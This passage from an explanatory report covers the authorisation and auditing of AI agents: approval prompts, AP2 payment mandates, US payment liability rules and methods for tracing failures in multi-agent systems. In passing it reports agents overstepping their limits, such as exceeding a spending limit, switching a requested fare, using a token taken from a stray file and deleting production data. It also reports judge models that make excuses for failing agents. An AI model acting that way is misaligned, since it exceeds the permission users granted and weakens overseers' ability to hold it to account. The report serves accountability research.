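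Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own checks, may add to the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. A permission prompt puts the approver in a similar position because the agent has already chosen the action.

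### The moral crumple zone

If an approved action causes harm, the authorisation record will show who approved it and when, to the second. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why that person may get too much of the blame. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

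One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters.

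In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own safety features, which might have braked in time, were switched off in self-driving mode.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and she writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. In her counterexample, software errors in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the press reported it only after months of inquiry. This suggests that an approver is more likely to be blamed if the harmful command was on the screen, even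 if hardly anyone would have understood it.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone to define who can fairly be held responsible within an organisation. Such people need discretion as well as a reason to fear punishment, and people in a moral crumple zone fear punishment but lack discretion. To have discretion, someone approving an agent's actions would need enough time and information to refuse, and would have to be able to refuse without being penalised.

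Authorisation records rarely cover the conditions under which someone gave approval. The record for tx-19 gives the second when Alvarez approved the grant, but not how long Alvarez spent looking at the attachment. It would be fairer evidence if it also included the exact prompt, how long Alvarez took to respond to it, and how many requests Alvarez had handled that day. If Alvarez had approved 300 requests at two seconds each, an investigator would have good reason to ask who designed the process.

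### Approving a limited batch

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests having people approve a defined batch of actions instead of each one separately. An auditor can still check every action, provided the grant lists what it covers. P-7, for instance, allows one grant to cover several documents for the same recipient.

At Northgate, the finance manager might approve a list of 12 invoices each Monday, showing the supplier, amount and invoice number for each. The bank or a payment gateway would refuse a thirteenth payment until she approved it. She would make one decision instead of 12, and could compare the invoices side by side to spot a duplicate or an unfamiliar supplier more easily. This advantage would be lost if the list grew to several hundred invoices and she approved it without reading it.

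The evidence for approving actions in batches is indirect. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to examine plans more closely, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have noticed a danger. A plan must also be turned into a list of specific permitted actions before anyone can check a log against it.

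In Yan's study, one group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The share of unrequested actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action separately. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked them about. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they applied to. The study doesn't directly test batch approval, because "spending money" is a much broader category than a list of 12 invoices. But it gives a reason for caution, because it shows that people who can decide in advance often put the decision off.

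Batches are less suited to coding agents, because nobody can list every command such an agent will need before it starts. Anthropic's solution is to have the classifier, rather than the user, review commands. This has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans since August 2026. Under a rule like P-7, the classifier's decision would not count as a person's approval. An accurate authorisation record would therefore show that a model allowed the command, and whether the user had chosen that mode or never changed the default.

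Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) likewise argue for concentrating human attention on steps that are consequential, are hard to reverse or affect other people, and the PocketOS deletion met all three criteria. Of the 63 public papers and documents on agents they examined, 37 clearly described how the system records or monitors what an agent does, but only six made clear at what point someone could stop the agent.

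## Signed permission in payments by agents

Signed permission for agents is most developed in payments. A purchase has a price and a payee that a program can check, and several companies already exchange messages about it before any money moves. Google announced the best-documented scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. AP2 records permission in mandates, signed statements of what a user allows an agent to buy or pay. The first version had intent, cart and payment mandates. Version 0.2 replaced them, according to the documentation of FARIGATE, a program that checks AP2 payments.

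### Checkout and payment mandates

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two mandates. A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of particular goods, and a payment mandate authorises payment for them. The merchant sees the checkout mandate and the companies that move the money see the payment mandate, so neither side learns more than it needs. The two mandates share a hash, which is meant to let investigators match them in a dispute.

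Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent may choose, while a closed mandate covers one finished checkout.

| Mandate | Contents | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | acceptable products and merchants | user | merchant |
| Open payment | limits on amount, payee and payment date | user | credential provider, card network, payment processor |
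| Closed checkout | one checkout, already signed by the merchant | user if present, otherwise agent | merchant |
| Closed payment | exact amount, payee and means of payment | user if present, otherwise agent | credential provider, card network, payment processor |

The credential provider is the company that gives the agent a means of payment, such as a token that stands in for a card number. If the user is present at the end, they see the finished checkout and sign the closed mandates directly. A user who wants to leave before then can sign open mandates containing the agent's public key, and the agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key. The companies checking the purchase then receive both the open and closed mandates and test whether it is within the limits in the open ones.

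The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The user therefore approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code, not a language model. The agent still drafts the mandates, so the user has to notice any mistakes.

In one arrangement described in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key instead of the user's. This weakens the signature as evidence in a dispute between the company and the user. The specification also lets one company play several roles, or all of them.

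AP2 relies on the agent's good behaviour to prevent some abuses. An agent must not use the same open mandate for a second checkout unless the first was rejected, but a merchant who sees only its own order can't tell whether the agent has broken this rule. The credential provider can more easily detect reuse because every payment mandate passes through it. The current specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't yet include the longer delegation chains that other kinds of token allow.

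### What the parties produce in a dispute

The merchant returns a signed checkout receipt and its payment processor a signed payment receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of the closed mandate it answers. In a dispute, an investigator takes both mandates and both receipts and does the following:

1. Verify the checkout mandate, including any limits in the open form.
2. Recompute the hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
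3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to the closed checkout mandate.
4. Verify that the payment mandate belongs to the same checkout.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to the closed payment mandate.

If all five steps succeed, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The investigator can get them independently of the agent's operator, because the merchant may also hold the checkout documents, and the credential provider, network or processor may hold the payment documents.

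According to its overview, AP2 is meant to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish who is liable. However, the specification doesn't set how long anyone must keep the documents, so a merchant could delete its copies after a month without violating AP2. It also sets no rules on how an investigator obtains the documents or how they affect the outcome.

### Running shoes, under 120 dollars, by Friday

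On Monday 7 December 2026, a buyer asks a shopping agent for "running shoes, under 120 dollars, by Friday", and then leaves it to make the purchase. The agent drafts two open mandates for her to approve. In simplified form, without the signatures and the agent's key, they might look like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [ {
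        "id": "shoes",
        "acceptable_items": [
          { "id": "road-w9",  "title": "Strider Road, size 9" },
          { "id": "trail-w9", "title": "Ridgeline Trail, size 9" } ],
        "quantity": 1 } ] },
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [ { "name": "Corner Sports" } ] } ]
}

{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
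      "currency": "USD", "max": 11999 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "name": "Corner Sports" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.execution_date",
      "not_after": "2026-12-11T23:59:59Z" },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the first mandate)" } ]
}
```

Each part of her request changed when the agent translated it into a mandate. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* matches products only by their exact identifiers, so a merchant's software can't check whether something is a running shoe. The agent therefore had to choose acceptable models in advance.

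The price limit is the easiest part. The maximum is 11999 because the protocol counts in cents and the buyer asked for a price under $120. A developer could still get this wrong, because AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A developer who thought the unit was dollars and wrote 120 would limit the buyer to $1.20.

The mandate captures "by Friday" least accurately. AP2 has a standard limit on the payment date but none on the delivery date, so this mandate only requires the agent to pay by Friday. Developers can define further limits, including a delivery deadline, but the merchant would need software that can process them.

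Here are three purchases the agent might attempt.

| Purchase | Signed mandates | Buyer's request |
|---|---|---|
| Strider Road, $129, arriving Thursday | broken: over the price limit | broken |
| Ridgeline Trail, $112, paid for on Wednesday, arriving the next Tuesday | met | broken: too late |
| Ridgeline Trail, $112, paid for on Wednesday, arriving Thursday | met | met, but she runs on roads and would never have chosen a trail shoe |

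The credential provider should refuse the $129 purchase and return a receipt with an error. If it lets the payment through by mistake, anyone with the mandates can prove that the agent exceeded its limit.

The late delivery is harder to prove. The checkout that the merchant signed may include its shipping terms, which would show that it never promised delivery by Friday. But the mandates have no field for the buyer's original words, so she would need a record of her conversation with the agent, which the agent's provider probably holds.

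Comparing the records would show nothing wrong with the third purchase. The buyer never mentioned roads, and she approved a list that included a trail shoe, though she may not have read it closely. A law-firm article published on Mondaq in October 2026 gives a similar example, in which an agent told to find the best deal on running shoes stays within budget but buys a pair the consumer would never have picked. Another Mondaq article calls such transactions "misauthorized". The agent is genuine and the credential is valid, but the result is not what the buyer expected.

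A merchant that doubts whether it can meet the buyer's needs can return an error called "unresolved_constraint" and bring her back to approve the finished checkout. She could then see the word "Trail" and the delivery date. But Corner Sports has received a valid order for a product on her list, so it has little reason to interrupt the sale.

### Bank accounts and debit cards: Regulation E

In the United States, the rules on who bears a loss depend on how the buyer paid. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. However, if the consumer gave that person a card, code or other means of access, the transfer counts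 as unauthorised only if the consumer had already told the bank that the person no longer had authority.

CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official interpretation, applies this rule to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer "fully liable". If the same rule applies to agents, the buyer, rather than her bank, would probably bear the loss on the $129 shoes, even with a signed record showing that the agent had exceeded her limit. The regulation excludes such transfers from its definition of unauthorized transfers, so evidence of a lower limit wouldn't help her unless she had notified the bank. This is stricter than treating them as "presumed authorized", as a law-firm alert on Mondaq describes them.

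According to the alert, the position between users and banks is largely settled, whether the third party is human or AI. The wording of Regulation E leaves a little more room for argument, because it defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank could answer that the buyer gave access to the company running the agent, or that the agent was only a tool and she initiated the payment herself. Either argument would leave her with the loss. She might reply that she handed over only a token with limits that the credential provider was supposed to check, not general access. The official comment was written with cards and family members in mind and doesn't address that situation.

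If an agent took bank details from a stray file, as the PocketOS agent took its token, the issue would be different because nobody had furnished the details to it. Carelessness alone wouldn't increase the consumer's liability. In the CFPB's comment on limits of liability, for example, a consumer who writes a PIN on a debit card keeps the usual protection. A consumer who leaves credentials in a stray file may therefore be better protected than one who deliberately gives them to an agent with a spending limit.

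### Credit cards: Regulation Z

Regulation Z has a similar rule for credit cards but uses a broader idea of authority. GovInfo's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorised use as use by someone who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Apparent authority is, roughly, authority that an outsider could reasonably infer from the principal's conduct. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, state or other applicable law determines whether any of these kinds of authority exists.

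The comment again makes the cardholder liable when someone they gave the card to exceeds the authority granted, unless the cardholder had told the card issuer to stop accepting that person's use. For unauthorised use, the cardholder's liability is at most $50. The cardholder owes nothing when someone without authority orders goods online using only the card number and similar details.

Signed mandates could matter more here than under Regulation E. According to the statute as published by GovInfo, a card issuer that sues to enforce liability must prove either that the use was authorised or that the conditions for holding the cardholder liable for unauthorised use were met. For the $112 shoes, the buyer's signed mandate would be strong evidence of actual authority. For the $129 shoes, it would show that actual authority was missing, so the issuer would have to rely on apparent authority or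 on the rule about people who exceed their limits.

Cardholders have another option even if they authorised the purchase. If a merchant won't resolve a complaint about goods, the cardholder can raise against the card issuer any claim they have against the merchant, up to the amount they still owe for the purchase when they first complain. This rule only passes on existing claims, so the buyer would need a reason why Corner Sports was at fault. The shop delivered the exact shoes ordered and promised no delivery date.

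In practice, she might still win. The first Mondaq alert warns that consumers who dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to claim instead that they didn't accept the goods or that the goods weren't delivered as agreed. The merchant usually absorbs the refund, and its payment processor can penalise or drop it if it has too many such refunds. Large merchants may be able to pass the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones have less bargaining power.

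### Business transfers: UCC Article 4A

A company that lets an agent send wire transfers falls under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. According to the alert, if a bank and its customer have agreed in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment order even if nobody authorised it.

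Suppose Northgate Joinery were an American company and its agent wired £900 under the £500 grant. If the agreed procedure only required the bank to check that the order carried a valid key, the bank could comply and Northgate would bear the loss. If the procedure also required the bank to enforce the £500 limit, the bank would have breached it and could not rely on the rule. A limit that the bank has agreed to check therefore protects Northgate far more than one recorded only in Northgate's own files.

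All three sets of rules mainly settle disputes with banks and card issuers, and don't determine whether the buyer can recover the money from the company that provides the agent. According to the alert, that question carries the greatest legal risk because the answer depends on contracts, what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A mandate proving that the agent broke its price limit could help the buyer greatly in a claim against the agent's provider, even if it helped little in a dispute with a bank.

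### Card networks and Verifiable Intent

Visa and Mastercard both issued rules or guidance for agents' payments in 2026. According to the alert, Visa requires a company that provides such payments to:

- register with the network
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction
- enforce limits that match the permission the user gave
- keep records, including details of each transaction

These duties closely resemble keeping an authorisation record and an action log. A provider that complies should avoid the network's fines, but a customer can still sue it for breaking a contract or exceeding the authority it was given.

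Mastercard has also developed a record format with Google, called Verifiable Intent. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, the record combines the consumer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. The consumer must complete a biometric check before the agent can buy anything.

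Despite its name, Verifiable Intent records the user's instructions and approvals, not what the user had in mind. Its documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, describes two modes much like AP2's. The user either confirms the final details of a purchase or sets constraints and lets the agent choose the products. In the second mode, a purchase like the trail shoes could still meet every constraint. The documentation leaves dispute resolution out of scope, as AP2's does.

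### American Express's purchase protection

American Express has promised to pay for some mistakes by agents. When it announced the plan in April 2026, its head of innovation, Luke Gebb, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that a purchase in which only the agent had made an error was a new kind of dispute that nobody had worked out how to handle. He said the company would credit the consumer, provided the agent was registered and had shared the customer's instructions.

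This would compensate the buyer without a finding that she or the merchant had done anything wrong. But the conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are narrower than the announcement suggests:

- The promise applies "in the future", to US credit cards issued by the company.
- The agent must be registered and must use the company's developer kit.
- The agent must send the company a purchase intent that the customer has authenticated.
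- The purchase must deviate from that intent.
- The customer must first try to return the goods, where a return is possible.

A successful claim can cover the full price and other reasonable charges caused directly by the error. The company may reject a claim if the request was "subjective or non-verifiable", and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It can also change the terms at any time, and had not yet published them in full.

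Under these terms, the $129 shoes look like a clear agent error. The late pair would qualify only if the authenticated intent included delivery by Friday. The trail shoes probably wouldn't qualify, because they match everything the buyer approved. If she had asked for "the best running shoes under 120 dollars", the terms should still cover a pair over the price limit, but they might not cover a complaint that better shoes were available.

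The exclusion makes sense for the company, which would otherwise have to pay when customers change their minds. It also removes protection from the requests where an agent's judgement is most useful. Laurence Booth, who runs Trust Payments, told ABC Money that intent becomes "much more subjective" when a shopper asks for the best option or good value, and that the industry still has to work out how to establish what the customer authorised.

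### Deployment and disputes

Most of these systems are at an early stage. Fortune (2026) reported in April that relatively few people were using agents to buy things, despite strong interest from technology companies and investors. In October, American Express published Intent Intelligence, a framework for recording a customer's instructions and limits, having the customer approve them, and issuing a token that the agent exchanges for a payment credential. ABC Money reported that the framework had no live integrations yet. Fourez wrote in March that Mastercard would add Verifiable Intent to its Agent Pay service in the coming months.

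The FIDO Alliance is trying to turn the competing designs into common standards. Google has contributed AP2 and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is reviewing both designs and may change them. Contributing a design doesn't make it a FIDO standard. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate tasks and how services can distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

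Data on actual disputes is scarce, so it isn't yet clear how often mandates would settle them. The available figures measure people's worries. In an August survey by the payments company NMI, cited by ABC Money, 58% of respondents feared that an agent could buy the wrong item and 60% were concerned about overspending. A signed price limit directly addresses overspending, but it does much less to prevent a wrong purchase unless the buyer can name the right item in advance.

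## Tracing harm through several agents

AP2's mandates deal with a single shopping agent, but a task may pass through several agents from different organisations. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The traveller's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To claim a refund, the traveller needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

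### Why separate logs may not join up

Suppose each organisation has an accurate log of its own part in the booking.

| Log | Time in that log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's app | 10:00:00 | traveller asks for a cheap flight to Oslo |
| Traveller's agent | 10:00:04 | asks agency for the cheapest economy fare |
| Agency's agent | 10:00:09 | asks airline for the cheapest business fare |
| Airline's agent | 09:58:41 | sells a non-cancellable business-class ticket |

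The airline's clock is about 90 seconds slow, so if an investigator sorted the entries by time, the ticket sale would appear to come before the request for it.

The logs may also lack a shared identifier. If the agency's agent sent the airline 40 requests that minute, the investigator has to work out which one led to this ticket. Matching the details can help, but an agent may change them as it passes a request on, as happened here with the disputed fare class.

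A third difficulty arises if neither the agency nor the airline recorded the request that passed between them. The investigator would know that the traveller's agent asked for economy and that the airline sold business class, but not which company's agent made the switch. PeerReview's exchange of signed hashes would stop either company from hiding the request, if both had joined such a scheme beforehand.

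### Passing an identifier with each request

In a draft submitted to the IETF, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every request carry an "audit context", which each agent copies into its own records and passes on. The context includes a trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole task, and a parent identifier, which points to the record that led directly to the current one. It also identifies the acting agent and whoever that agent acts for. The context can travel in the headers of a web request or inside an access token.

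In the flight example, all four records would share a trace identifier, such as trace-71. The airline's sale record would list the agency's request as its parent. The agency's request would link to the request from the traveller's agent, and that request to the traveller's original instruction. An investigator could follow these links to put the records in order, no matter how wrong the airline's clock was.

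The draft proposes four types of record:

- interactions, such as a user's prompts and approvals
- actions, recorded where they take effect
- delegations from one agent to another
- changes in what an agent is permitted to do

The last type lets an investigator reconstruct an agent's permission at any moment. In one of the draft's sample records, a user's approval at 10:02 extends an agent's permission from reading a calendar to writing to it. Another sample, with the same trace identifier, shows that the agent created a calendar event at 10:00 and already had permission to write. The samples are only meant to illustrate the format, but in a real log this conflict would raise the question of whether the agent created the event two minutes before it was allowed to.

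An agent that drops the identifier or names the wrong parent would break the trail. Records kept by the services that agents call can expose some of these errors, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude. The identifiers also reveal information about customers and business partners, because each company can see who took part earlier and roughly how large the task is. The draft suggests replacing the list of participants with an opaque code at the boundary between organisations, but investigators would then depend on whoever holds the key to that code.

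The IETF has not adopted the draft, which expires in March 2027. Its field names are placeholders, and the rules for passing the context along are still a proposed work item. Companies could already use W3C Trace Context, a web standard for following requests between programs, but it would need extensions to cover identity, delegation and permission.

### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

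Financial regulators faced a similar problem after 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their joint account on 30 September, almost five months later. The orders had passed through many exchanges, brokers and trading firms, which did not share a common identifier for each order.

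The joint CFTC-SEC report on the 2010 flash crash traced the start of the collapse to an automated program selling a large number of stock-index futures. The program set its rate of selling by trading volume, regardless of price. As other automated traders bought and resold the contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. The program's own log would show that it followed its instructions, so an investigator needed the other traders' records to see the feedback loop.

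In 2012 the SEC adopted a rule requiring exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders for US shares and listed options. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. It links the records of each order from creation to execution or cancellation, and brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. These requirements address mismatched clocks and missing identifiers, but the database doesn't cover futures, where the 2010 sale took place.

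Who should pay for it has been disputed. In July 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's order dividing the costs between exchanges and brokers. A similar database for AI agents would be harder to set up, because agents that book flights, send emails and change software have no single regulator that could make all their operators report.

### The last agent to act and the cause

Once the logs are joined, the airline's agent is the last to act and the easiest to blame, although it sold what the agency's agent requested. A counterfactual test is more informative. An investigator replaces one action with a correct one, keeps everything before it unchanged, and reruns what follows to see whether the harm still occurs. If the agency's agent had asked for economy, the airline's agent would presumably have sold an economy ticket.

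Researchers who study failed agent runs call an error decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. Where several errors pass this test, they choose the earliest:

*t*\* = min{*t* : correcting step *t* turns the failure into a success}

Choosing the earliest error is a convention. The traveller would also have got a cheap ticket if the airline's agent had questioned the odd request, but the formula identifies only the agency's agent. That may be enough for someone who wants to fix the system, but a court might want to know whether the airline should have noticed.

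*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a real run in which an earlier agent, not the last one, caused the error. The task was to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer.

### Finding the responsible agent and step from a log

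Who&When, published in 2025, was the first benchmark for tracing a multi-agent failure to the responsible agent and the decisive step. It contains 184 failed runs in which experts labelled both. In 126 of them, software assembled the team of agents. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and average about 52 steps, compared with about nine for the rest. According to Du and Chen, the best of the original methods, in which a language model reads the log, identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

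Several methods from October and November 2026 do better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace information backwards from the failure. They then have a model judge, for up to four candidate errors, whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Guo and colleagues examine where one agent uses another's output, and distinguish agents that introduce an error from those that pass it on or repair it.

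The other two methods learn from labelled failures. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on a language model's internal activations as the model processes the log. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler system that ranks log entries by the words and word fragments they contain.

| Method | Hand-designed team | Automatically assembled teams | Planted errors |
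|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 32.8% | 50.0% | not tested |
| Guo and colleagues | 31.0% | 54.0% | 56.6% to 80.9% |
| Jin and colleagues | 33.3% | 45.4% | 91.4% |

The figures show how often each method found the exact step. The first two columns cover Who&When's natural failures. The hand-designed team has only 58 runs, so the difference between 31.0% and 33.3% is little more than one run. Finding the agent is easier. Liao and colleagues' method identified the correct agent in 74.1% of those runs and in 66.7% of the others.

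The last column uses *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then inserting an error, so the step where each failure began is known. Duan and colleagues' method found the exact step for 90.9% of the planted errors it was tested on, but for only 27.1% of the 218 natural failures in TraceElephant, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026).

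Training explains some of this gap, because Jin and colleagues and Duan and colleagues trained their methods on thousands of planted errors. It can't explain all of it, because Guo and colleagues' method needs no training, yet it found 80.9% of planted errors in Magentic-One runs and only 31.0% of natural ones. Run length probably matters too, since the method's accuracy on planted errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. Planted errors can also leave clues. Guo and colleagues found that one field in the Magentic-One data revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs, and they removed it before testing.

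None of these four papers tested the most capable models of late 2026, but using a newer model wasn't enough to solve the problem. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna examine the log one step at a time, it found the exact step in 19.0% of the hand-designed team's runs and 32.0% of the others.

Long logs are also expensive to process. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated details, such as numbers and identifiers, back to the steps that produced it. Its tests included 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps. With two models, selecting steps this way was slightly more accurate than the best alternatives and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. A shared trace identifier could make these links explicit, so software wouldn't have to infer them.

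Low benchmark scores may partly reflect how the failures are labelled. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible causes, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer makes models look worse than they are. Having several plausible causes is useful to engineers, who can investigate each one, but less helpful to someone deciding who should pay, because two defensible answers may point to different companies.

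Access to the system itself can improve judgements about failures. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model that could run code and tests while investigating failures agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 among the annotators themselves. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and a score of 1 is perfect. The model was sorting failures into categories, which is probably easier than finding the exact step that went wrong. Weaker models tended to blame defects in the task and produce plausible defences of the agent, which is a worrying bias in a tool meant to hold agents to account.

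### Running the events again

All the methods in the table infer what would have happened from a finished log. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that such inference can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They want investigators to restore a saved state from the middle of the run, change only the suspected cause in the history shown to the agent, and let the agent continue.

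A restored state must behave like the original, and a matching hash does not guarantee that it will. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Every restored copy had the same hash as the original state, but the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the snapshots had omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers.

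Comparing the copies would have missed the problem, because copies of the same state always agreed. An investigator who checked only the final score would also have missed it, because the score was the same in every case. Saving the position in the random sequence removed the differences.

Even if a model's output can be repeated exactly, an investigator can't ask a real airline to sell the same seat again, so most disputes between companies would need a simulation of the other side's systems.

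An agent can also pass on harm without sending a message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment called ChainSWE, in which coding agents worked through a series of bugs. Agents that started each task with a clean copy of the code fixed 58.9% of the bugs, while those that inherited the results of earlier work fixed 36.5%. An investigator who examined only the messages between agents would have missed the harm passed on through the code.

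### Audita and graded responsibility

Du and Chen's Audita combines a protected record with a counterfactual test. As well as signing each message, the sender lists the earlier messages it is acting on and the effect it is committing to produce. Investigators define the harm as a condition that software can check, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. The analysis then has four stages:

1. Collect every verified message that leads to the harm through these references.
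2. Discard messages whose effects never reached the harm.
3. Find the smallest sets of remaining actions whose removal would have prevented the harm, and grade them.
4. Run the events again to confirm each result.

An action that should have happened but didn't, such as a command to halt that nobody sent, can also count as a cause. The grade is

*ρ* = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

where *X* is a smallest set of actions whose removal would have prevented the harm, *W* is any set of other events that the test has to hold as they actually were, and the bars mean the number of members. An agent receives the highest grade of any set that includes one of its actions. If removing one command would have prevented an accident, its sender's grade is 1. If two agents sent commands and either would have been enough, investigators must remove both, and each agent's grade is 1/2. The grades are not shares of the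 blame and need not add up to one.

A finding of culpability requires more than causing harm, so Audita separately checks which duties applied to each agent and whether the agent breached them. It can therefore report that an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or caused harm without breaking a rule.

Audita's main guarantee is that it never finds an agent culpable if that agent's own recorded conduct met its registered duties, even if other agents conspire against it. The conspirators can still make the agent a genuine cause of the harm, for example if one of them follows the rule "if the victim sends a message, issue a harmful command". In 600 simulated attacks, the attackers always raised the victim's causal grade to 1, but Audita never found the victim culpable and always named the attacker.

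The proof assumes that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. The ChainSWE result shows that the second assumption could easily fail unless the record also covers changes to shared files. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to an unrecorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility but made no false attributions.

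The guarantee also depends on the list of duties. Changing the duties but not the causes altered who was culpable in 69.8% of cases, so whoever writes the duties has great influence over the verdict. Du and Chen also prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, no standard based only on recorded conduct can both clear every agent that did its duty and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm.

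Audita was tested on a team of agents solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately introduced faults. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the answers and a verifier. Measured against reference grades, the version of Audita that didn't know the correct answers had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. In 95% to 98% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so a method that names a single culprit would have missed one of them.

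A second test used simulated incidents modelled on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita matched the reference grades exactly for every type of incident. In 300 accidents with no culprit, it assigned no blame, whereas the language models assigned blame every time, even though their prompt allowed the answer "none". Because the reference grades follow the same theory of responsibility as Audita, these tests measure how well Audita applies that theory, not whether people would find the results fair.

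Audita has no clear advantage when nobody can rerun the events. On Who&When, it identified the right agent in 40.8% of runs and the right step in 32.1%, about as often as the language models it was compared with. The computing time for exact analysis also doubles with each additional candidate, and with a limit of one second it could handle about eight candidates.

### When every action is permitted

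Suppose ten companies on an industrial estate share a fuel tank that contains 100 units. Each company's agent is authorised to draw up to 15 units. The estate's fire pump uses the same tank and needs 10 units in reserve. One morning, all ten agents request 15 units. The first six take 90 in total, the seventh takes the last 10, and the other three get nothing. A fire breaks out that afternoon, and the pump has no fuel.

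An auditor who compared the log with the grants would find no violation. The grants require only that each withdrawal *x*ᵢ be at most 15, while the pump's safety depends on the total:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀ ≤ 90

No individual grant can express this condition, because whether a withdrawal is safe depends on what the other agents have done. If five agents have already drawn 15 units each, a sixth withdrawal of 15 leaves exactly enough for the pump. If six have done so, another withdrawal of 15 empties the tank. The agent's grant is the same in both cases and allows the withdrawal either way.

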